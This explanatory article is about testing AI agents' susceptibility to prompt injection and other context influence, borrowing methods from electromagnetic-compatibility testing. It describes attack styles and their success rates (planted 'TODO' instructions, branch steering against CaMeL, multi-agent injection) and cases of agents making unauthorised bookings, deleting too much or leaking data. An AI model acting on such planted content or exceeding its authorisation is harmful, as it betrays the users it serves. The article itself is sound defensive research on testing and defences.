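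Other studies suggest which kinds of clutter matter. In *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pop-ups cut the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for computer use, from 24.2% to 10.3%. The agent sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was in plain view. When a window closed by accident, the agent could mistake the change for a result of its own last action. Crowding alone may do little harm. In *WinDeskGround* (2026), the models that were best at locating items on a screen stayed 70% to 80% accurate with up to 12 windows open, and did much worse only when something covered the target.

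A pop-up can also reach an agent through more than one channel. Some agents see a screenshot, while others read the accessibility tree, a text description of the screen originally meant for tools such as screen readers. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) therefore adds its pop-ups to the end of that text. Testing only the screenshot doesn't show how the agent handles the same pop-up as text.

*ENVS* (2026) has a useful design for testing innocent interruptions alone. While the agent works, software imitates another person using the same computer, for instance by taking notes or browsing folders. These interruptions can delay or distract the agent but can't make its task impossible, so failures are easier to interpret.

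### What shopping agents choose

Shopping is a convenient setting for measuring influence because the agent's choice of product is a single, clear action. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. Each agent compared two similar products in separate browser tabs and put one in the basket. In some trials, the researchers added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people also chose between the same products.

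The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection.

| | Viewed first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |

Ratings affected most models far more than they affected people. The added line affected GPT-5 only slightly more than it affected people, but affected Claude Sonnet 4 almost four times as much. When both products had the same rating and price, the line's effect rose to 53.3 points for GPT-5 and 55.9 for Claude Sonnet 4. There are no human figures for that condition, so comparing 55.9 with the 9.9 for people would exaggerate the difference.

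Most users would want an agent to consider ratings and prices, though perhaps not to let a small difference in rating almost decide its choice. The order in which the agent opened two tabs is irrelevant to the products, so the 88.8-point effect on GPT-4.1 Nano is clearly unwanted. The added lines are harder to classify, because a two-for-one offer is useful information, while "best seller" may or may not matter to the user.

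Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied position more closely. Their mock shop shows eight products in two rows of four, and they shuffled the positions and randomly changed the labels, prices and ratings. They then estimated how much each feature adds to a product's appeal $U$, assuming that the chance of choosing product $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}.$$

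If position had no effect, each of eight identical products would have a 12.5% chance of being chosen. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to $U$ compared with the bottom row, and the second column adds 0.557 compared with the fourth. The model is therefore $e^{1.781}$, or about 5.9, times as likely to choose a product in the second place of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner, with chances of about 27% and 4.5%. GPT-4.1 preferred the top left corner, at about 37%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the third place in the top row, at about 20%.

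Labels also changed a product's chance of being selected. When that chance started at 10%, a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" label raised it to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Instructions from the user reduced some of these effects but not others. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position, it still mattered about as much. Position also mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, so the cause isn't simply how the models process images.

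A model update can reverse an effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. All the models in these two studies are more than a year old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents.

Sellers can also exploit these tendencies. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing features. On average the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Such a description contains no instruction and may be entirely true, so a filter for planted instructions would have nothing to detect.

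### Small changes to the user's request

A user's harmless wording can also lead to harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoElicit, a program that searches for such wording. It starts with ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that use a computer.

1. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly happen during the task and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. This pair is called a seed.
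2. Other models check that the new wording still looks like a realistic, harmless request.
3. The agent carries out the request, and another model examines the record for unsafe actions.
4. If it finds none, AutoElicit revises the wording and tries again, up to ten times.

In one task, the agent had to create a user account with limited access to a computer. After a small change in wording, it turned on password logins for every account, which made the whole system easier to attack.

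For Claude 4.5 Haiku, AutoElicit found a harmful result for up to 72.5% of the 109 seeds based on operating-system tasks. The original versions of these tasks had produced no harm in five runs each. Human reviewers agreed with 79.5% of a sample of the cases AutoElicit had flagged as harmful. Applying that rate here would lower the 72.5% to about 58%, but this correction is rough because the sample also included results from the stronger Claude 4.5 Opus.

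AutoElicit starts from wordings chosen to cause trouble, gets several attempts and stops when one succeeds, so the 72.5% doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. The results do show that harmful wordings are often close to harmless ones. Jones and colleagues also tested 117 wordings that people had verified on seven other agents, three times each, and 35% to 54% of the wordings led to harm at least once, depending on the agent. Many harmful wordings left a limit unstated. For example, a vague request to clean up files led the agent to delete too much.

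AutoElicit changes the user's request, the one input that is supposed to determine the agent's task. Its results therefore show that agents are fragile but don't measure influence from an unintended channel.

The results are relevant to the incident in Cincinnati, where the agent began installing software right after the user sent one ambiguous word, "Continué". That word may have mattered as much as the thread did, so anyone repeating the incident would need to vary the word and the thread separately.

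## Measuring a channel's influence and deciding what counts as a pass

A tester can check the influence of any channel in an agent's list by repeating a session with and without it, which is much easier with a simulated mailbox than in a working lab. Nobody has done this for the thread in the Cincinnati session.

### A paired test

The test has five steps.

1. Fix the task, the model and the harness. Every run uses the same request, model version, system prompt, tools and saved memory. The tools should be simulated, so that no real supplier gets an invitation. The tester resets the calendar and the memory before each run, because a booking left over from one run could affect the next.
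2. Choose one channel and look up its permitted influence.
3. Write a neutral and an altered version of the content. They should be about equally long and sit in the same place, since extra length may change the agent's behaviour by itself. Howard's two quiz files are a good model because they differed only in the hidden text.
4. Run the agent many times with each version, alternating between them. If all the neutral runs took place on Monday and all the altered ones on Friday, an unannounced change to the model in between would look like an effect of the content.
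5. Compare how often each action occurs.

The first step includes minor settings, such as the limit on how many turns an agent can take. Rashidi varied this limit, but the paper gives conflicting results. According to the text, the limit made no difference, but a chart of the design lists attack success rates of 10% with a limit of 3 turns and 65% with limits of 5 and 7. Testers should keep the limit fixed until someone settles which result is right.

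Published benchmarks rarely isolate one factor like this. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the patterns they found in INFUSE are only associations. For example, attack success varied with how many steps a model usually takes, but the association nearly disappeared when they compared runs of the same model.

The comparison has to cover tool calls, since covert attacks leave no sign in the final reply. Rashidi counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appears in the arguments of a real tool call. Exact matching is too strict, since two emails with the same purpose rarely use the same words. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a defence against prompt injection, turns each call into a short description and measures how similar the descriptions are. For emails, it compares only the recipients. That would miss a confidential quote pasted into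 a message to the right person, so a tester should choose which fields to compare for each tool.

The agent's final answer still matters. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that had got past their defence and found that 73% worked through the agent's answer, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

A tester can run the whole task, or replay a recorded run up to the point where the content arrives and let the agent continue from there. Replay takes less compute and guarantees that the agent sees the content. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents, with attack goals that an agent could achieve in one turn. According to the report, replaying a run on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour, perhaps because the model has to continue from steps it would not have taken. Replaying a single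 turn also misses delayed effects, such as a note saved now that leads to a wrong booking later, so whole runs are the better basis for a final verdict.

### The noise floor

An agent's actions vary between runs even when its input stays the same. This variation is the noise floor. To measure it, the tester compares two batches of runs with identical neutral content, so any difference between the batches is noise.

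Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it pick the most likely token every time, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Rashidi used temperature zero throughout and still found that single runs could diverge, although the overall rates were repeatable.

If an action has the same probability $p$ in two batches of $n$ independent runs, the difference between the two observed rates will fall within about

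$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

in 95% of cases. With 200 runs in each batch, that is about 2 percentage points for an action with a probability of 1%, and about 10 points for one with a probability of 50%. A difference of 6 points would therefore stand out for a rare action such as an unauthorised booking. It would mean little for the choice between two equally good time slots.

Real batches can differ by more than the formula predicts, for example if the provider's servers behave differently from day to day. That is a reason to measure the noise floor as well as calculate it. More complicated measures, such as the edit distance in the RealGUINoise study, may have no simple formula.

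### Four hundred runs of the supplier-meeting agent

Suppose the buyer asks for one call with the timber company, and the tester chooses the text of attachments as the channel. This text is allowed to influence the agenda but not which meetings the agent books. The neutral version of the attached price list has a paragraph about delivery times. In the altered version, that paragraph is replaced by one of the same length about the sawmill tours that new customers usually take on Thursdays, which contains no request to book anything. Any booking other than the one call counts as unauthorised.

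The agent makes an unauthorised booking in 2 of 200 runs with the neutral list and in 14 of 200 with the altered one. The rates are 1% and 7%, so the estimated influence is 6 percentage points. The 95% interval is

$$0.06 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{200} + \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{200}} \approx 0.06 \pm 0.04,$$

or about 2 to 10 points. The paragraph about tours very probably makes unauthorised bookings more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs. With only 20 runs of each version, the tester would have expected one or two unauthorised bookings in total and could have concluded nothing.

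The two bookings in the neutral runs also need an explanation. Perhaps the agent sometimes books twice after the scheduling service returns an error. These bookings are faults in the agent, but the paragraph about tours did not cause them.

All 400 runs used one request and one paragraph, so the result applies to that pair. To estimate how the agent behaves across its work, the tester also has to vary the requests, and the number of different requests then matters as well as the number of runs. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 96 test conditions from 24 base cases in *Influence Is Not Authority*, but they treat their sample size as 24 because conditions built from the same case are not independent.

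### When nothing goes wrong

Now suppose the tester tries another paragraph and sees no unauthorised bookings in 300 independent runs. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p = 1\%$ it is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

so a true rate of about 1% is still just compatible with a clean result at the usual 95% level. An agent with that rate that arranges 50 meetings a week would make an unauthorised booking about every two weeks. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after $n$ clean runs is $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. Small tests rule out very little. For Rashidi's results of 0 in 20, the 95% intervals go up to 16%.

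This limit holds only for the content tested, so a limit from 300 clean runs with one paragraph doesn't apply to a different paragraph. If the tester instead draws 300 paragraphs at random from a large collection and runs each once, the limit applies to the average over that collection.

An attacker doesn't choose at random, though. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that most published attack success rates still come from a fixed set of attack texts. These rates measure robustness only to that set, and tests in which the attacker adapts have repeatedly overturned them.

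### Grading disturbances

Military EMC testers look for the weakest disturbance that makes equipment fail, and agent testers can do the same. Text has no unit like volts per metre, but a tester can vary its relevance, apparent authority, position and repetition. For the sawmill tours, the grades might look like this:

| Property | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A tour of an unrelated company | A tour of this supplier's sawmill | A tour described as preparation for the call |
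| Apparent authority | A former customer's remark | The supplier's usual practice | A claim that the buyer's manager has approved it |
| Position in the attachment | Last page | Middle | First line |
| Repetition | Once | Twice | On every page |

The tester starts with the weakest grade and runs perhaps 50 trials at each grade. Because agents fail only some of the time, the tester defines failure as a rate, such as unauthorised bookings 5 percentage points above the neutral rate. When a grade seems to exceed that limit, the tester repeats it and the grade below it with several hundred new runs each. The lowest grade that still exceeds the limit is the threshold of susceptibility. Each run must start with fresh memory so that earlier exposures don't affect the result, just as an EMC tester lets equipment recover before raising the field again.

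A version that looks stronger may have less effect. Zhu and colleagues tried four styles of attack on the same tasks. Against GPT-4o, a planted instruction with the prefix "TODO" succeeded 3.5% of the time, and an elaborate "important message" that named the user succeeded 51.0% of the time. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 63.4% for the "TODO" prefix and 6.2% for the important message. The Llama figures are worth rechecking because they don't fit the paper's remark that the important message worked best. If they are right, the order of the grades depends on the model, and a tester who stopped at the first clean result could miss a failure. A few runs at every grade would reduce that risk and take little effort.

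Fifty runs per grade is also close to the minimum. In Rashidi's experiment, with 20 runs for each wording, even a gap of 35 percentage points just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.054$).

### Finding the most susceptible task

Attack success in INFUSE varied widely between tasks, so a tester who picks a task at random may pick an unusually safe one. As in EMC testing, the tester first looks for the most susceptible cases. For instance, the tester could do 10 short runs of each of 20 typical requests under a strong disturbance, then use the few most affected requests in the full test.

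The full test needs new runs because the worst result in a preliminary test is partly bad luck. If each of 20 requests had a true failure rate of 5%, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least one of them failed two or more times in 10 runs. The measured failure rate for that request would be at least four times its true rate.

Public results can suggest which tasks to test first. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* gives item-by-item results for that benchmark, covering 29 models and 1,081 items, with about three-quarters of the model-item pairs filled in. If most models fail on a certain kind of item, the tester can write a similar task for their own agent. That agent may still do worst on a different task because of its particular tools and instructions.

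### Testing combinations

Varying one property at a time shows what each does alone but can't reveal interactions, such as a claim of authority that works only at the top of a document. Rashidi calls the set of four studies a factorial design, but each study changes one factor and holds the others constant. The results therefore don't show whether the most effective wording at the first tool call would also be the most effective at the third.

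A true factorial design tests every combination of the properties' settings. If each of the four properties has a weak and a strong setting, there are 16 combinations, and running each one 25 times takes 400 runs. To estimate the effect of apparent authority, the tester compares the 200 runs with the strong setting against the 200 with the weak one. The other properties' settings are equally common on both sides, so their effects balance out. The same 400 runs give equally large comparisons for relevance, position and repetition. Testing the four properties one at a time, with 200 runs for each and 200 neutral runs, would take 1,000 runs.

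Someone has to write and check a text for each combination, so it may be worth running only half of them. A fractional factorial design chooses the half so that it stays balanced:

| | Relevance | Authority | Position | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| 2 | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| 3 | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| 4 | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
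| 5 | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| 6 | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| 7 | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| 8 | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Each property is strong in four rows and weak in four, and every pairing of settings for any two properties appears twice. With 50 runs per row, the total is again 400. However, this design can't distinguish some combined effects. If relevance and authority do extra harm together, the data look the same as if position and repetition did, and the tester has to run some of the missing combinations to find out which pair is responsible.

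The number of combinations grows quickly when models and defences vary too. *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026) tests AI systems that assess loan applications across 16 models and five attack routes, with and without tags that mark untrusted content. Testing every combination would require 160 conditions.

### Isolated variables and adaptive attacks

Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, presents an "adaptive, isolated-variable method" from a study of 14 models. Isolating a variable, as in the paired test, leaves only one likely cause for a difference in results. With 14 models, that variable could be the model itself, with the task, harness and text kept the same. An adaptive test lets the attacker revise the text after seeing it fail, which gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve.

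The two aims can conflict. If the text adapts to each model, 14 models may face 14 different texts, and a difference in their failure rates could come from the texts rather than the models. Gray Swan's automated attacker has a related problem because it had trained against Claude models, so *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution in comparing models.

A tester can get most of both benefits in two stages. In the first, the attacker adapts to each model separately, and the tester keeps every text that works. In the second, the tester stops adding to the collection and runs all of it against every model. The success rates from the first stage show how each model fares against an attacker targeting it, and those from the second allow a fair comparison between models.

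### Tracing an action to part of the context

After a failure, the tester needs to know which text caused it. This is usually clear in a paired test, but when a real run fails, there may be hundreds of candidate texts across 19 channels.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, find the responsible text by deleting parts of the context at random.

1. Divide the context into pieces, usually sentences.
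2. Delete a random selection of them and calculate how likely the model would have been to give its original response from what remains.
3. Repeat this with other random selections, at least 32 times.
4. Fit a simple equation to the results:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the original response, $b$ is a constant, and $v_i$ is 1 if piece $i$ was present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the score for that piece. A weight of 3 means including the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by about 20. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter.

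In one of their examples, 32 rounds of random deletion were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Deleting each sentence separately would have taken 98 rounds and could miss an instruction that appears twice, because the remaining copy might still cause the response. Random deletion sometimes removes both copies.

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. But they tested it on two small models from 2024, and on written answers rather than tool calls. The method also needs the probability of a given response, which companies that sell access to their models may not provide.

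Later work applies the idea to agents. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) first scores each component of an agent's history, such as a message or a tool result, and then scores the sentences in the highest-ranked components. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides test cases for such methods. In its example, a planted tool result is the main cause of an unsafe action, and a later step links it to the action. A method that attributed the action only to the step just before it would miss the channel that needs fixing.

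*TRACE* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a language model reads the record of a failed run once and looks for the cause, relying mainly on the agent's written reasoning. This costs a sixteenth as much as examining each step separately. But He and colleagues warn that an agent under attack may give a false justification for what it did. Reading the record can suggest which text caused the failure, and the tester can then check by rerunning the task with that text replaced.

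### Running the task again without the request

MELON checks for actions that the agent would take even if the user had asked for something else. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the harness runs the model again with the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce a similar tool call, the call probably came from the content, so MELON stops the agent. The harness also saves the calls from earlier second runs for comparison, because an agent with no real task may act on the planted instruction sooner.

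Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack success rate, averaged over four styles of attack, fell from 16.06% to 0.24%. MELON also stopped the agent in 9 of 97 tasks with no attack, a false positive rate of 9.28%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues call these real security risks, which is reasonable as a warning, but the user did ask the agent to follow those instructions. With no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. The method also roughly doubles the number of model calls.

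AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, does the reverse. It keeps the user's request and reruns the step with versions of the outside content that are less able to steer the agent. A tool call that disappears in the rerun probably depended on that steering. AttriGuard gives the rerun the same earlier steps as the original so that the two runs don't diverge. No attack from a fixed set succeeded, and the agent completed about 3% fewer tasks and used about twice as many tokens. When the attacker knew the defence and could adapt to it, 6.6% of attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for other defences that had done well against fixed attacks.

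A later audit by Ahad and colleagues shows a difficulty with all such methods. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user supplies Alice's account number in one version, and the agent looks it up with a banking tool in the other, but the transfer is identical and equally authorised. They built 24 such pairs and scored them by how much the action depended on outside content and how much on the user. Getting the detail from the tool instead of the request made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than sending the money to a stranger did.

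No cut-off on the score worked well. One that never flagged an authorised transfer missed most of the unauthorised ones, though the scoring method had to be reconstructed from a published description. AttriGuard had trouble with the same cases, blocking 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases were built to isolate this one problem, so the results don't show how often it arises in practice. In a separate test on 14 tasks that were more natural, with outside text that conflicted with the request, AttriGuard did much better, cutting the rate of the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%.

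### Criteria for passing

The pass criteria therefore have to cover what the agent did and whether it had permission, not just how much the channel influenced it. The three criteria for electrical equipment can be adapted to agents as follows.

- **Criterion A:** the agent takes the same actions as with neutral content, apart from differences that the channel's permitted influence allows. The agenda may mention sawmill tours, but the agent books one call with the right supplier.
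- **Criterion B:** the agent's work may get worse, but it makes no unauthorised change to the calendar, files, memory or anything outside. It may take longer or write a thin agenda. The next task, with normal content, must go as usual.
- **Criterion C:** the agent may stop, as long as a person can restart it from a known state. It may ask the buyer what to do, but it must not leave a half-finished booking behind.

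Any harmful action is a fail under all three. If the channel list permitted the action, the list needs correcting too.

Criterion B requires the tester to inspect the agent's memory after the run. A completed task isn't enough evidence for criterion A, because Ahad and colleagues found that ordinary measures of task success don't always reflect whether the agent did what the user had authorised.

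The right criterion depends on how common the disturbance is and how much harm a failure would do. Criterion A suits content the agent sees every day, such as a chatty email or the security banner. For a rare mishap, such as a tool that returns half a record, B or C may be enough. C is often the best response to an obvious attack, because the buyer would probably want to know about it.

If one harmful action means failure, a longer test is harder to pass. An agent with a 0.1% chance of acting harmfully on each run has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 runs and a 37% chance of passing one of 1,000. The tester must therefore fix the number of runs in advance and report it with the result. Otherwise, a developer could get a pass by stopping early.

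### A sample test table

The results below are invented, apart from the first row, which repeats the worked example. The tester decided beforehand that criterion A is met only if the upper end of the 95% interval for unwanted influence is at most 5 percentage points. The tester also decided to count a call outside working hours as unauthorised.

| Channel | Altered content | Criterion | Neutral runs | Altered runs | Result |
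|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of attachments | Paragraph about sawmill tours | A | Unauthorised booking in 2 of 200 | 14 of 200 | Fail |
| Banner on outside email | Security warning in place of a parking notice | A | Supplier not invited in 3 of 200 | 5 of 200 | Pass: upper end about 4 points |
| Date and time zone | Clock eight hours out | B | Call outside working hours in 0 of 200 | 52 of 200 | Fail |
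| Error messages | Error with no explanation | C | Agent stops in 0 of 200 | Stops and asks in 31 of 200, no unauthorised change | Pass |
| Text of emails | Planted request to forward recent quotes | C | Quotes forwarded in 0 of 300 | 0 of 300, no unauthorised change | Pass: true rate could be about 1% |

A full table would have at least one row for each of the 19 channels, and some failures under criterion A would be false alarms. Even if no channel had any influence, at least one of 19 independent 95% intervals would exclude zero about 62% of the time. The tester should repeat a narrow failure with new runs before anyone redesigns the agent, although a harmful action needs no such confirmation.

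### When to test again

A pass applies to the agent that the tester examined. Some changes call for more retesting than others.

- After a change of model, including a new version of the same model, repeat every row. The noise floor, the most susceptible task and the order of the grades may all have changed, just as one update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's position preference in the shopping experiments.
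- After a change to the system prompt, repeat the most susceptible task for every channel, along with any row that passed narrowly. The system prompt may influence every action, so no channel is exempt.
- After adding or changing a tool, test its description, results and error messages. Then repeat the rows for any channel whose content could lead the agent to use it. If the buyer's agent gains a payment tool, an email that could once cause only a wrong booking might now cause a wrong payment.
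- After a new kind of attack appears, add it to the table and run it on every channel that outsiders can write to.

An agent's memory can also change without any of these. Richard and colleagues recommend stating in advance when test evidence expires and who is responsible for any remaining uncertainty. They base this on a review of 240 military and other testing practices, but they don't establish how quickly results go out of date.

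A tester can look for such changes by repeating a small set of neutral runs every week, once with the original memory and once with a copy of the agent's current memory. If the runs with the original memory differ from the first results by more than the noise floor, the model or the harness has probably changed. If only the runs with the current memory differ, something the agent saved is probably the cause.

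## Why passing tests is not enough, and what design adds

Even if the supplier-meeting agent passes every test in its table, its owner can't conclude that it is safe. EMC engineers have already worked out the reasons for electronic equipment. Pissoort and Armstrong argue in *Why is the IEEE Developing a Standard on Managing Risks* (2016) that immunity tests alone, however strong the disturbances, can't show that a digital system is safe enough for uses where a failure could kill someone.

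### What immunity tests miss

Equipment may stay in use for many years while the phones, chargers and power converters around it change, so nobody can predict which electromagnetic disturbances it will be exposed to. Yet safety engineers need to be 99.99999% sure that a disturbance won't kill a given person in a given year. This is because Britain's Health and Safety Executive requires a cost-benefit analysis of possible improvements when a risk of death exceeds one in a million per person per year, and engineers generally allot a tenth of that risk to electromagnetic disturbances. Members of standards committees estimate that the usual immunity tests cover 80% to 95% of everyday disturbances. The two percentages measure different things, because a disturbance outside the tests may do no harm, but the gap is very large.

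A digital system also has too many states to test. Pissoort and Armstrong give the example of a system with four inputs that each take an 8-bit value and sixteen that are either on or off. The number of possible combinations is

$$2^{4 \times 8 + 16} = 2^{48} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}.$$

At 100 nanoseconds each, running through the combinations once takes about 326 days. The 2016 paper mistakenly gives $2^{41}$ combinations and 2.3 days; *Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?* (Armstrong and Pissoort, 2019) gives the correct figures. In a radio-field test, the tester would have to repeat the full run at each of about 230 frequencies just to cover 10 to 100 MHz, which would take more than 200 years.

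Pissoort and Armstrong add that testing a sample doesn't help, because digital systems are non-linear and results for 99% of the states can't be used to reliably predict the other 1%. This is true of any particular untested state, but a random sample can still put an upper bound on the overall failure rate. Ruling out a rate above one in ten million would take about 30 million runs without a failure. The sample would also have to resemble the conditions that the equipment will meet, so testers would still have to predict those conditions.

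Disturbances can arrive together, although testers apply them one at a time. Pissoort and Armstrong cite work by Michel Mardiguian showing that a radio field can make equipment much less resistant to bursts on its cables. Age and ordinary use matter too. One motor drive's emissions were ten times as strong as in its standard test when it ran hot, at full load and on a slightly high supply voltage, because those conditions made its filter less effective.

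Test signals are also simpler than real ones. Pissoort and Armstrong describe two cases of equipment that passed at 100 V/m when the wave's strength varied at the usual 1 kHz, but failed at 0.01 V/m, a field 10,000 times weaker, when it varied at the operating frequency of the equipment's own circuit. The engineers found both faults by luck, because they also had to test with a square wave, which contains many multiples of its basic frequency, and one of those multiples fell close to the operating frequency. Doubling the original test level to 200 V/m would not have revealed either fault.

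### The same gaps in tests of agents

An agent's surroundings change faster than a factory's. Every new supplier, website or tool can put text in its context that no tester has seen, and a test table with 19 channels covers only a tiny fraction of the possible contexts. Real channels have far more than two versions each, but even with two there would be $2^{19}$, or 524,288, combinations. At one minute per run, trying each combination once would take 364 days, and trying each 200 times would take about 200 years. Running many copies at once would take less time but wouldn't lower the total cost.

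A table that changes one channel at a time can also miss the effects of combinations, such as the thread and the ambiguous word in the Cincinnati lab.

In tests of AI agents, a fixed set of attack texts corresponds to the 1 kHz test signal. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that a recent model resisted every attack in a selection of existing benchmark cases, with or without a defence. When the researchers generated new cases with other combinations of properties, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded against the model without a defence. As with the equipment that passed at 100 V/m, the first result was accurate but applied only to the kind of input tested.

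### Heavy shielding and safe states

Pissoort and Armstrong describe two remedies. One, used by the military, is to put critical electronics in a rugged enclosure with shielding, filters, surge protection and backup power, which Armstrong calls the "Big Grey Box". It works without anyone having to list every disturbance, but it is heavy and expensive, and it needs regular maintenance.

The other remedy is to assume that some interference will get in and design the system to detect the resulting errors while it runs. The system then corrects the error, switches to a backup or moves to a safe state, in which it can't do unacceptable harm. The techniques come from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. They include codes that detect corrupted data, and duplicate channels whose results the system compares.

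The imaginary temperature controller could have two sensors on separate cables. If their readings differed by more than 2 °C, the controller would run the cooling pump, since a tank that is too cold is safer than one that is too hot. This would protect the tank from interference at a frequency that nobody tested, as long as the interference didn't shift both readings by the same amount.

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published this approach in 2020 as the standard IEEE 1848. According to IEEE's *EMC and Functional Safety*, the standard identifies which established safety techniques work against interference and explains how to adapt them. *EMC Risk Management*, published by In Compliance, adds that the standard provides checklists and covers a product's whole life. Engineers still carry out immunity tests but no longer have to rely on them alone.

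### Isolation with CaMeL

The closest thing to a shielded box for agents is CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. It builds on a pattern with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the buyer asks the agent to send a reminder about Wednesday's call to the address in the timber company's last email.

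1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions but none of the emails. It writes the whole task as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. The program passes the email to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, and asks it for the address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
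5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that email may go only to known addresses. If the address is unknown, it asks the buyer.

The program might look like this:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="timber company")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the reply address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: our call is on Wednesday at ten")
```

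Nothing in the email can add a fourth line to the program. This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. Outside text may determine which of the program's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't create new ones. The guarantee covers harmless text as well as attacks, so a paragraph about sawmill tours couldn't cause an extra booking unless the program already allowed for one.

The email could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The last two steps are meant to catch this flaw, which the two-model pattern had, but they work only if someone has written a good policy. Willison worries about asking ordinary users to do that.

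Attackers can also exploit a plan's branches, especially when the agent works through a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program without seeing the screen, with branches for every situation it could foresee. The programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Many included a step for closing cookie notices. In an attack they call "branch steering", the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Checking the screenshot against the page's code caught only some of the fake notices. Asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw didn't stop a related attack that altered the pixels of an advertisement.

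CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't extend automatically to a group of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database. The coordinating agent put the result into a message to the third, which treated the message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The fix is to send instructions and data separately and have the interpreter refuse to mix them. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models, each tested on 949 cases.

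### Labels and hidden variables in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose one step at a time. FIDES uses information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where the labelled data can go.

1. Every piece of data gets two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it.
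2. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. It is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.
3. When a tool returns data that would make the planner's context untrusted, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
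4. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer is hidden too, unless the planner asks to see it.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks a policy. An action with consequences must come from a trusted context, and information may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

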